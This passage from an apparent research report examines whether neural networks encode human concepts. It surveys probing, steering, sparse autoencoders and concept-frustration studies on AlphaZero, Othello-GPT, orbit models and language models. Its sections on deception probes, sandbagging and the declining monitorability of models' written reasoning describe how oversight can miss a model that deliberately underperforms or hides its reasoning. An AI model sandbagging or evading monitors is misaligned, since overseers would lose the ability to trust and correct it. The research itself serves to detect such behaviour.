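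McGrath and colleagues studied which concepts AlphaZero relies on by predicting its evaluation of a position from human concepts. The values AlphaZero appeared to give the pieces converged on the conventional ones. King safety and mobility gained weight later in training than material count did. Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which adjusts for particular combinations of pieces, had a weight of almost zero. Probes could read it from early layers but not from the last one. AlphaZero may therefore encode imbalance without using it, although early layers might use it in an intermediate step.

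Probing shows only correlations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) steered AlphaZero on puzzles grouped by strategic theme, with 100 positions per theme. Pushing the network's activations along a theme's direction could make it solve more of that theme's puzzles, and the directions that scored best as probes helped most. The network therefore uses some human strategic concepts.

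Of all the probing results, those from AlphaZero best support the natural abstraction hypothesis, because imitation cannot explain them. But they support it only for learners in very similar circumstances. Engineers gave AlphaZero the board, the types of piece and the rules, and it pursued the same goal as human players. The results provide little evidence about concepts such as honesty, which do not follow from the rules of a game.

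Networks can represent similar concepts and still prefer different moves. When McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero again from a different random start, probing gave very similar results. Yet after the first moves of the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, two of four training runs put about 90 percent of their probability on one reply, and the other two put nearly as much on a different one.

### Concepts that grandmasters lacked

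Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) also studied the reverse case in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looking for concepts that AlphaZero has and chess experts lack. In one example, most players would attack the enemy king with a rook, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

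Nobody could label positions with a concept nobody had, so they used AlphaZero's own choices. During its search, the network prefers one line of play to others. They looked for a direction v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · (activations on the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations on a rejected line)

at every step, and for several rejected lines at once.

Schut and colleagues tested whether each direction was useful by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checking whether that version improved on new positions. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the directions. A further test, for novelty, eliminated 27.1 percent of the rest because patterns in human games could account for them about as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games.

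Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. The percentages show how often each grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Puzzles at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Each grandmaster solved between one and five more puzzles than before. There was no comparison group, and the two sets of puzzles may have differed in difficulty, so this is weak evidence about how much the grandmasters learned. One of them called a plan "not natural", which fits the idea that AlphaZero uses considerations that human training discourages.

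A grandmaster giving AlphaZero feedback might well have marked the queen's retreat as a mistake. The study shows that a network can share many concepts with experts and also have concepts that experts would misjudge. It does not test this report's main concern, which is concepts that experts have and the network lacks.

### The Othello board in other terms

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move turns over the opposing discs it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of squares such as "D3, E3", with no description of the board, the disc colours or the rules. After training, the model continued games with a legal move 99.99 percent of the time.

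Li and colleagues then tested whether probes could predict if each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, only slightly better than on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer, which can combine activations in more complex ways, were wrong as little as 1.7 percent of the time. The extra layer hardly helped on an untrained network. The model's activations evidently encoded the board, but apparently not in a simple form.

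Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation of the board by changing the probes' labels. When they trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose from about 75 percent to 99.6 percent.

| Disc | Player to move | What the model encodes |
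|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine |
| Black | White | Theirs |
| White | Black | Theirs |
| White | White | Mine |

These terms suit the model's task, since the rules are the same for both players and the model predicts moves for each in turn. They also explain why the first probes failed. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum am + bt + c can be positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. For a black disc, m and t are either both 1 or both −1, and the sums for these two cases add up to 2c, so c would have to be positive. The sums for the two white cases, where m and t differ, also add up to 2c, so c would have to be negative.

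The model also uses this encoding. Nanda and colleagues shifted the activations for one disc from "theirs" to "mine" and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The shift reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10. Li and colleagues had obtained similar results by a more complicated method, even for boards that no legal game could produce.

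*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether OthelloGPT stores a second copy of the board. The researchers deleted the directions that the probes had found and trained new linear probes, which were only 33 percent accurate, no better than guessing among three answers. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) reports that the directions for the 64 squares are related, because the encoding represents the square and the owner of its disc as separate components.

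Othello-GPT is a clear example of a network that encodes a human concept in other terms, because it represents discs as "mine" or "theirs" rather than black or white. Suppose an overseer prefers games in which black holds the corners, and a learner fits a weighted sum of the model's activations to her ratings. The sum cannot express her preference, even though the model tracks every disc and uses that information. Once the learner can multiply "mine" by whose turn it is, a few ratings might be enough to learn the preference. The first probes failed to find the colours, but this was weak evidence that the model didn't represent them.

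The result moderately favours Wentworth's side, because the model learned to represent the board without human guidance, and a single multiplication converts its representation into the one people use. But finding that conversion depended on somebody guessing the right terms. This is easy in Othello, where researchers know the rules completely, but may be harder for a concept such as honesty.

### Planets without Newton

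A probe trained on millions of examples can find a concept that a handful of corrections would never get the network to use. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a different test, the *inductive bias probe*. The researchers train an existing network further on a small set of new labels and examine how it extends them to new cases. For example, if the network bases its answers on the Othello board, it should give the same answer for two games that reach the same board by different moves, whatever the labels are.

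They first tried this on planetary orbits. Their network learned from 10 million simulated solar systems, each a series of positions generated by Newton's laws, and predicted the next position with an r² above 0.9999. In Newton's theory, the gravitational force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

(mass of planet × mass of sun) / distance²

A network that used Newton's law of gravity should quickly learn to predict the force. Vafa and colleagues gave their network 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system as examples, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used software to find a formula that matched its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19 × a mass)), which does not include distance. A comparison model given the true masses and positions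 recovered Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues also found poor results on Othello. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a trained transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.70 for treating games with the same board alike and 0.62 for separating games with different boards. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. They found that the trained networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves, and training had only required the networks to predict those moves.

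This seems to conflict with the nearly perfect probes of Othello-GPT. The difference may be partly that Vafa and colleagues' networks were weaker, since their preferred move was legal only about 90 percent of the time. But a network can also use a concept for one task without relying on it when learning another. Human feedback is usually a small set of new labels, so the inductive bias probe comes closer than an ordinary probe to measuring what an overseer needs to know. The network may encode and use the board, but a few labels may not single it out, because they fit "same legal moves" as well as they fit "same board".

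*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit result to the network's design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, and the network was given no information that neighbouring symbols represented neighbouring locations. A linear probe recovered locations from these symbols with an r² of only 0.86, and a network cannot compute distances or forces without a good representation of location.

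Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary numerical coordinates, with noise added so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions each network could see. Under Newton's laws, two successive positions are enough to determine the next one if they are close together in time. With more positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse to the planet's path, as Kepler did before Newton.

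| Past positions visible | r² for force | r² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The network with access to 100 positions made better long-range predictions, so force was not the more useful concept for its task. That network is best described as encoding force in other terms, since a planet's position determines the force on it in these simplified orbits. Vafa and colleagues' original network may not have encoded force in any form that could be recovered with a few labels. Liu and colleagues did not steer their networks, so they have not shown that the networks use either concept.

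Force is a concept for predicting the natural world, the kind of concept on which Yudkowsky expects the most agreement. Yet a network can predict orbits almost perfectly without it. This is evidence against a simple version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which good prediction is enough to produce the concepts people use. The evidence is modest, because the networks were trained only on orbits. The network given a long history also did converge on a human concept, though it was Kepler's and not force.

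### Truth in language models

Language models learn from text full of human distinctions, so it isn't surprising when a probe finds some information about whether a statement is true. An overseer who corrects false statements needs to know whether the model represents the difference between true and false the same way across topics and wordings, and whether her corrections would change that representation.

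Early probes did not find a concept of truth. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers in 2023 to recognise true statements from a model's activations, and how Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes failed on statements containing "not". The probes may have learned something that merely correlated with truth in their training data.

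*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) locates this failure in particular layers. Probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect from the fourth layer on. On negated versions, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. They may have been detecting whether two things belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Probes from the middle layers handled both forms well. A researcher who tested only plain statements would have had no reason to prefer the middle layers.

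Some truth directions affect behaviour in new settings. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions, to train a classifier and find steering directions. The classifier and directions also improved the answers of Meta's Llama 2 on two collections of general knowledge questions. However, all three tests used multiple-choice questions about facts, so the new settings were fairly similar to the original one.

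*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared a general truth direction with directions specific to one domain. Steering with most of the specific directions made the model more truthful, raising its truthfulness score by 0.05 on average. Steering with the general direction reduced truthfulness, and steering with the direction for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) reduced it even more. The paper concludes that a general direction may be good enough for monitoring a model, but that reliably changing its behaviour seems to require specific ones.

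Here the model uses a concept that an overseer's feedback does not single out. If she corrects false answers about medicine, her feedback fits a general concept of truth, but it also fits a narrower distinction that works only for medicine. The steering results suggest that the narrower distinction has more influence on the model's answers.

If every example used to train a probe comes from a conversation in which the model answers truthfully, "this is true" and "the model will say this" fit the labels equally well. The probe could learn either, just as training could produce either of Christiano and colleagues' two reporters. Examples in which the model says something false can distinguish the two concepts.

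*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) fitted a probe to mixed data and recovered the truth perfectly, even though the model often gave false answers to a "rival". The truth was therefore encoded, but steering gave no sign that the model used the probe's direction. In one condition, the model answered the rival truthfully about 20 percent of the time, and steering along that direction left the figure between 21.4 and 22.6 percent as the size of the push increased eightfold. However, the pushes were small, at most 8.6 percent of the typical size of the activations, and the model may act through a different direction from the one the probe reads.

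Papers also differ in what they count as an effect. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) measures how far steering shifts a model's preference between answers, and notes that this preference can shift without changing the answer the model gives. It also takes its truth directions from TruthfulQA and tests them on the same dataset, so an improvement might reflect a better fit to those questions.

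### A medical danger the model does not report

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a concept that a model encodes but mostly fails to use. Physicians wrote short descriptions of medical cases, some of them hazardous, and board-certified physicians judged them. A linear probe on the language model Qwen 2.5 7B distinguished hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2 percent, but the model's written answers identified only 45.1 percent of the hazards.

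The paper calls the difference a gap of 53 percentage points, but it compares the probe's AUROC with the share of hazards the model caught. That share depends on how many false alarms one accepts, while an AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds. If the probe's scores for hazards and for harmless cases followed bell curves of equal width, the probe would catch about 91 percent of hazards while wrongly flagging 5 percent of harmless cases. A large gap would probably remain, unless the model almost never raises a false alarm.

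A second probe partly predicted which hazards the model would miss, with an AUROC of 81.4 percent. Even so, the paper reports that methods for editing the model's internal workings could not correct its errors. Since the model already distinguishes medical hazards, an overseer does not need to teach it what they are. She needs to get it to act on that distinction, and the probe does not show her how.

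### Deception in new settings

*Rift* (2026) reports the most favourable result on deception. A probe trained only on lies in English detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.000. Probes also transferred, though less completely, between model families and between ways of getting the model to lie. The prompts that produced lies were longer than the honest ones, so the researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length, and the result across languages held.

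Padding removes the difference in length, but the content still differs. If a prompt tells a model to lie, a probe might detect the instruction instead of the deception, even across five languages, because the instruction can have the same meaning in each. If a model deceived someone without being told to, the probe would have no such instruction to detect.

Probes do less well when they face a different kind of deception from the one they were trained on. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on one kind of deception in a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and tested them on three others. Ordinary probes often relied on surface features of their training examples. But when they restricted the probe to a few well-chosen directions among those along which the activations vary most, it did nearly as well as a probe trained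 on the new kind of deception.

Those directions are hard to choose without access to the new setting. Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the examples that activated each direction most and least, and judge whether the difference between them looked like deception in general. This closed 78 percent of the gap to the best-case result on reports about insider trading, but only 25 percent on *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) explores another way to choose directions, based on the hypothesis that deception carries over between settings through the character a model is playing.

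Yoo and Skapars' results suggest that the model has something close to a general concept of deception, and that narrow training data are not enough to single it out. This moderately supports Carlsmith's view that human text gives models human-like concepts, and offers little support for the idea that a language model would lack a concept of deception altogether. The probe results are not evidence of a gap like the one in some vision encoders, which miss visible differences between images that people find obvious.

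The same results do not remove Yudkowsky's doubt about training, because an overseer's feedback is also a small set of examples from particular settings. If she penalises false reports about insider trading, the model may learn to avoid features peculiar to those reports and continue to sandbag. The ordinary probes learned to detect those same features.

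## Whether anyone can show that a concept is absent

Ordinary deception probes did badly on sandbagging, but a better choice of directions in the same network did somewhat better, so part of the failure was due to the probes. One good probe can find a concept, but showing that a concept is absent requires ruling out every way the network might encode it. An overseer whose corrections keep failing therefore can't be sure whether the model lacks her concept or already has it, and the right repair depends on which is true.

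### When a probe finds nothing

A probe can miss a concept that the model represents if it tests for the wrong kind of encoding or reads the wrong layer. Linear probes missed the colours of Othello discs because the network stored the discs as "mine" and "theirs", and recovering the colours took a multiplication that no weighted sum can perform. Truth probes failed on sentences containing "not" when they read early layers.

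A probe can also be trained on too few examples. Suppose a network's activations consist of 4,096 numbers and a researcher has labelled 200 photographs as fragile or sturdy. Unless some photograph's activations are a weighted sum of the others', a linear probe can fit those 200 labels perfectly, and it could fit random labels just as well. A poor score on new photographs may then mean only that 200 examples were too few to determine the probe's weights.

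### When the probe does the work

A more powerful probe can find more complicated encodings, but its score may then reflect what the probe learned in training rather than what the network represents. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this by giving each word an arbitrary label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. If "cup" is always 7 and "plate" is always 3, no network has a matching concept, so a probe that predicts the labels well has memorised the label for each word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real concept minus its accuracy on the arbitrary labels. With invented numbers, a probe that scores 97 percent on parts of speech and 92 percent on arbitrary labels has a selectivity of 5 points. A simpler probe that scores 96 and 71 percent has a selectivity of 25 points, so its score on parts of speech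 is better evidence about the network.

Accuracy and selectivity can rank a model's layers differently. In ELMo, an early language model, Hewitt and Liang found that probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second, but were much more selective on the second. But low selectivity doesn't show that a concept is absent, because a network can encode parts of speech and also preserve each word well enough for a probe to memorise it.

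Control tasks don't detect when a probe relies on a feature that is only correlated with the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe is likely to use other features even when the concept's own features would give perfect accuracy. For example, one number in a network might be 1 for fragile things and −1 for sturdy ones, and another might be 1 for shiny things and −1 for dull ones. In the training photographs, every fragile thing is shiny and every sturdy thing is dull. A probe trained to output 1 for fragile and −1 for sturdy could put all its weight on the first number. But training usually favours small weights, and two weights of 0.5 have a sum of squares of 0.5, compared with 1 for a single weight of 1. The probe therefore weights both numbers equally. For a dull, fragile plaster figurine, it outputs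 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which favours neither answer, even though the network's number for fragility is 1.

If the network had only the number for shininess, a probe would still have classified every training photograph correctly. A probe that relies on shininess can therefore miss a concept that is present or make an absent one seem present.

It also weakens a common test of whether a network uses a concept, which is to delete the direction a probe reads and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Kumar and colleagues showed that such deletions can leave part of the concept behind and, in the worst case, destroy all the information needed for the task.

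### Dictionaries and descriptions

A complete list of what a network represents would settle the matter, because an overseer could check whether her concept was on it. *Sparse autoencoders* are the best-known attempt to produce one. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Training minimises

(error in the rebuilt activation)² + λ × (total strength of the directions used)

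so a larger λ makes it use fewer directions at a time. Researchers then name each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, showed that these dictionaries are incomplete. When they added directions from a larger dictionary to a smaller one trained on the same network, some of the additions improved the rebuilt activations, so they carried information the smaller dictionary had missed. The entries are also not basic units, since a direction for "Einstein" could break down into others for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Whether a concept has its own entry therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

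The missing part can be large. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the best reconstructions of the time usually left a language model predicting text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language instead of using a fixed dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the originals.

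A concept could therefore easily go unmentioned. Suppose a concept appears in 1 percent of inputs and, when it does, shifts the activations by as much as they typically vary. It accounts for about 1 percent of the variance, so the descriptions could omit it every time with little loss of accuracy. They can also mention things that aren't in the text. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the passage never mentions, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right.

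The researchers could confirm some findings that a concept was present by changing the model's activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, a description of its activations suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering worked only about half the time. Researchers cannot run this test on a concept that the description leaves out.

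Researchers keep finding things with better tools that they missed with older ones. The Jacobian lens, a tool for reading the concepts in a model's middle layers, averages measurements from many positions in a text, and some positions are noisy enough to spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations, measures each group separately and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In preliminary tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in models' reasoning. A researcher who found no sign of a concept with the older lens might have wrongly concluded that the model lacked it.

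### Two cups the model cannot tell apart

An overseer can test behaviour without knowing how a network encodes anything. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, works out what such tests can establish. The theory describes any agent, human or machine, by how it sorts inputs into classes whose members it cannot tell apart. Its reply to an input s is

reply = E(P(s))

where P gives the class and E chooses a reply for that class. The agent therefore treats every member of a class in the same way.

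Suppose a robot clearing a table sorts objects by shape alone. Its overseer wants it to place glass gently in a rack and toss plastic into a box.

| Object | Robot's class | What the overseer accepts | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass cup | Cup | Place | Toss |
| Plastic cup | Cup | Toss | Toss |
| Glass plate | Plate | Place | Place |
| Plastic plate | Plate | Toss | Place |

The robot makes no mistakes if she tests only the plastic cup and the glass plate, but if she tests both cups, it must get at least one wrong, whatever rule it follows for cups. Because P(glass cup) = P(plastic cup), it gives both cups the same reply, and no reply is acceptable for both. More generally, if an overseer distinguishes two inputs that a model represents identically, and no reply suits both, then testing both reveals the missing distinction.

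The robot does separate cups from plates, which an overseer who sorted only by fragility would not. If the robot fails the test, it falls short only on this pair, and it may still make finer distinctions than the overseer elsewhere.

The result depends on the robot carrying no memory from one test to the next, its classes having sharp boundaries, and her grading its replies correctly. If the robot chooses at random, it may pass by luck. When it places cups with probability p and tosses them otherwise, it gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter. Testing each cup five times reduces the chance of a perfect score to less than one in a thousand. She also has to test both members of a merged pair, and Mahran does not estimate how many tests it takes to find such a pair.

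Inferring a missing distinction from a failure takes a stronger assumption than predicting a failure from a missing distinction. A robot that can tell glass from plastic might still toss the glass cup because nobody has told it that the overseer minds. Its failure would show that it can't tell the cups apart only if it would handle them correctly whenever it could distinguish them. That requires the robot to have learned which distinctions the overseer expects and to act on them. A model that has a concept but doesn't use it violates this assumption. Passing is more informative, since a robot that reliably handles both cups correctly must be able to tell them apart.

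Telling inputs apart is necessary for having a concept but isn't sufficient. A robot that read a serial number on each object could tell all four apart and learn the right action for each, but this wouldn't help it choose an action for a fifth. Language models are an extreme case. As Mahran points out, any system that can copy its prompt can tell all prompts apart, so its wrong answers come from a lack of competence rather than an inability to distinguish inputs. The theorem is therefore little help in determining whether a language model has a concept of honesty. It applies better where a system compresses its input, for example when an image encoder turns two visibly different photographs into the same activations before passing them to the rest of the model.

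The robot cannot report the gap either. When it is shown the cups one at a time, it gives the same report about each. Showing it both together might help, but Mahran's theory treats the pair as a new input, and nothing guarantees that the robot will detect the difference between them.

The theory also gives a formal reason why a probe's failure to find a concept is inconclusive. If a probe gives different readings for two inputs, their activations must differ. But matching readings don't prove that the activations match unless the probe gives each activation a distinct reading, which most probes don't do.

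Researchers can prove that a concept is absent when two inputs that differ in that concept produce identical activations and no information about the difference can reach the output by another route. For the robot with the coffee cup, anyone can check this by reading its two features. In a large network, different inputs rarely produce identical activations, so researchers have to ask whether the rest of the model can use the difference.

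### When known concepts pull against each other

All the tests so far start with a concept somebody can name. *Concept frustration* describes a way to detect that a list of concepts is incomplete before anyone knows what is missing.

Its main example is a traveller who believes the earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. She expects one to rise as the other falls. But if she travels towards the centre of the earth, both distances shrink. She has no concept of depth, and without it she can't explain how her two concepts are related.

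For two known concepts A and B and an unnamed feature U, the paper defines frustration as

sign of (similarity of A and B) ≠ sign of (similarity of A and U × similarity of B and U)

The two distances are negatively correlated, so the left side is negative. Depth is negatively correlated with both of them, and the product of two negatives is positive, so the signs differ. Three quantities can all be negatively correlated with one another, with correlations as low as −0.5 for every pair, so this mismatch is not a logical contradiction. It does suggest that the relation between A and B depends on something else.

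The researchers took the known concepts from a concept bottleneck model and the unnamed features from a sparse autoencoder, both trained on the same activations. Each concept or feature is a direction, and an ordinary Euclidean comparison depends only on the angle between two directions. Their *task-aligned* comparison gives more weight to directions along which a small step would change a classifier's answer, measured on cases where the classifier is nearly undecided. The degree of frustration is the size of the product of an unnamed feature's similarities to two known concepts, so similarities of −0.6 and −0.5 give 0.3. For each pair of known concepts, the researchers used the unnamed feature with the highest degree of frustration.

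To test the measure, they trained models to predict whether a hidden treasure lay within a certain distance. They ran 50 simulations on a round earth and 50 on a flat one, where depth has no effect on the distances to the poles. Task-aligned frustration was significantly higher on the round earth (p = 0.0054), while the Euclidean version showed no significant difference (p = 0.118). In further simulations, omitting a frustrating concept made concept bottleneck models less accurate without making the task harder for an ordinary classifier.

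The tests on real data used concepts that the researchers already knew to be in conflict. In 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic, positive and negative sentiment opposed each other, but the intensity of the sentiment rose with both. In photographs of gulls and terns, white upperparts and a gull-like shape tended to occur together, but a solid wing pattern was more common with white upperparts and less common with a gull-like shape. In both tasks, adding the third concept to the model's list reduced the task-aligned frustration between the other two (p = 0.0488 each time) but did not change the Euclidean measure. The evidence is thin, since each p-value is barely below the usual threshold and comes from ten training runs that share most of their data.

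The measure finds gaps in the list of supervised concepts, not in the network. The unnamed features come from the network's activations, so the network must encode a frustrating concept in some form. If the network did not encode depth at all, the autoencoder would find no direction for it.

The formula also misses some gaps in the list. In the warehouse example, "fragile" probably correlates with both "glass" and "thin", which correlate with each other, so all the signs agree and the gap goes undetected. The formula would miss any gap if the classifier's answer depended on the same single direction in every case, because the task-aligned signs would then always agree.

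### What the leading teams now expect

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break networks down into understandable parts and explain how the parts work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on December 3 that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating activations into text is going better, and Anthropic runs monitors based on tools that do this, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Smith and other members of that team, describes it as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

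An overseer who wants to prove that a concept is absent would need something close to the complete account that both teams have stopped treating as their main goal. Monitors can be useful without one, because they only have to find some of the problems. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, draws the same distinction. He is optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

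Written reasoning is also becoming a worse substitute. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. The absence of any mention of fragility when a model reasons about how to pack a box is therefore now weaker evidence that fragility played no part in its decision.

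*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that the company Goodfire found individual neurons easier to interpret than researchers had assumed, and that most have a single identifiable role. Removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. If these findings hold for the leading models, whose designs are not public, the contents of those models would be easier to list. But average loss can rise only slightly even when a rare concept disappears entirely, as is also true for text descriptions.

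### What would justify calling a concept missing

Raynal, Slangen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations*, propose a procedure for deciding whether a model's errors come from its representation or from something else. They have not tested it on real systems, but it guards against blaming the representation too soon. In one example, a classifier is right 95 percent of the time but keeps failing on one small group of cases, even after retraining. The group's labels may be wrong, its cases may be unlike the training data, the input may lack some relevant context, or the representation may merge cases it should separate. To find the cause, they would check the labels independently, measure the missing context, and then compare the current representation with an enriched one on the same unseen cases. If the errors remain after the first two checks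 and only the enriched representation removes them, the representation is the most likely cause.

In a companion example, errors rise after someone replaces a sensor. Recalibrating the sensor removes the errors, so no concept was missing. Raynal and colleagues also allow the verdict "non-determined" when the evidence fits several explanations equally well.

A convincing case that the glass-tossing robot lacks the concept of fragility would combine three kinds of evidence. The overseer would start by making clear what she wants and testing the robot several times on each object in many pairs that differ in fragility and little else. If the robot treats both objects in each pair alike, it either doesn't distinguish them or doesn't use the difference.

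Probes can help to decide which. Researchers would try several kinds, linear and nonlinear, on every layer of the robot's network. To check that the probes are strong enough and have enough examples, they would train the same kinds of probe on another network's activations for the same photographs and confirm that those probes find fragility. They would also confirm that probes can find some other concept of similar difficulty in the robot's network. If the probes pass both checks but cannot find fragility in the robot's network, weak probes and scarce data are unlikely explanations. If they do find fragility there, the robot probably has the concept or a close correlate, and photographs of dull fragile things and shiny sturdy ones would help to tell which.

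In the last step, the researchers would supply the concept to one copy of the robot through an extra input that marks each object as fragile or sturdy. A second copy would receive the same corrections but not the extra input. If only the first copy learns to handle new objects properly, the problem was the missing distinction rather than too few corrections. This step alone would be inconclusive, because an extra input can also help a robot that already encodes fragility in a form that is hard to use.

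All three together would support only the claim that probes of this power, trained on this many examples, cannot find the concept of fragility in the network, which doesn't prove that the network contains no trace of it. That claim is usually enough for an overseer. If a probe trained on 10,000 labelled photographs cannot find the concept in the robot's network, a handful of corrections is very unlikely to find it and would have to create it instead.

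## Whether feedback can add a concept or only select one

If probes cannot find a concept of fragility in a robot's network, an overseer's corrections would have to create it. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learners cannot gain concepts by testing hypotheses. He was writing about human minds, but the argument applies to any learner that learns by testing hypotheses.

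### Fodor's circle

Suppose a child works out the meaning of "fragile" by guessing that it applies to things that break easily and checking the guess against examples. To make the guess, she must already be able to think about things that break easily. So she has learned which of her existing concepts the word names, without gaining a new one.

Fodor's 1975 argument has three premises: all learning consists of confirming hypotheses, learners can form new hypotheses only by combining concepts they already have, and most concepts named by a single word cannot be broken down into others. He concluded that people are born with nearly all such concepts, including "carburettor". Deigan (2021), in *Don’t Trust Fodor’s Guide in Monte Carlo*, explains that Fodor later accepted that people might acquire concepts in some way other than learning, but still called the idea of concept learning "per se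 confused".

The two-feature robot from the laptop example fits Fodor's description exactly, because all it can do is combine height and length.

### Stars, kangaroos and counting

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, rejects the first two premises. One of her examples is the indigo bunting, a bird that migrates by the stars. As a nestling, it watches the night sky, finds the point around which the stars turn, and stores the pattern of stars there as north. When researchers made a planetarium sky turn around a different point, the birds later steered by that point. A bunting learns north without comparing candidate norths or building "north" out of simpler concepts. Carey thinks people do something similar when they see their first kangaroo and immediately form a concept of that kind of animal.

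In both cases, the learner already has a structure that the new concept can fit into. The bunting's brain is ready to use north as a reference before it has learned which direction north is, and the person already thinks in terms of kinds of animal. A robot that learns from feature traces has a similar start, because its designers supply an untrained network and a procedure for training it.

Counting is harder because children have no such place ready. American middle-class children can recite the number words soon after they turn two, but they need another year and a half to two years to understand how counting gives the number of things. They learn what "one" means, then "two" seven to nine months later, then "three" and "four". The later words are only placeholders in a memorised list. Eventually children notice that when they count three things, the last word they say is the one they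 already use for three. They conclude that each word in the list means one more thing than the word before it. Carey calls this *Quinean bootstrapping*, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

Rey (2014), in *Innate and Learned*, objects that bootstrapping presupposes the expressive power it is meant to create. He distinguishes *possessing* a concept (having the potential to use it) from *manifesting* it (having it available for thought). In his view, bootstrapping can only manifest concepts the learner already possesses. Carey replies that possession in this sense is empty, because nobody denies that people had the potential to develop the concepts they end up with.

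Carey also discusses a computer model that learned to count to ten after considering more than 11,000 hypotheses, all built from numerical and logical concepts that its designers had supplied. The model shows that a learner could learn to count by selection. She answers that nobody has shown that young children have all that logical machinery, so the model does not establish how they learn.

### What a network could represent

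Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, distinguishes two meanings of "hypothesis space". The *latent* space contains every hypothesis the learner can represent, and the *explicit* space contains those it is now considering. Similarly, an English typewriter with endless paper could produce *The Tempest*, but nobody can read or edit the play until someone types it.

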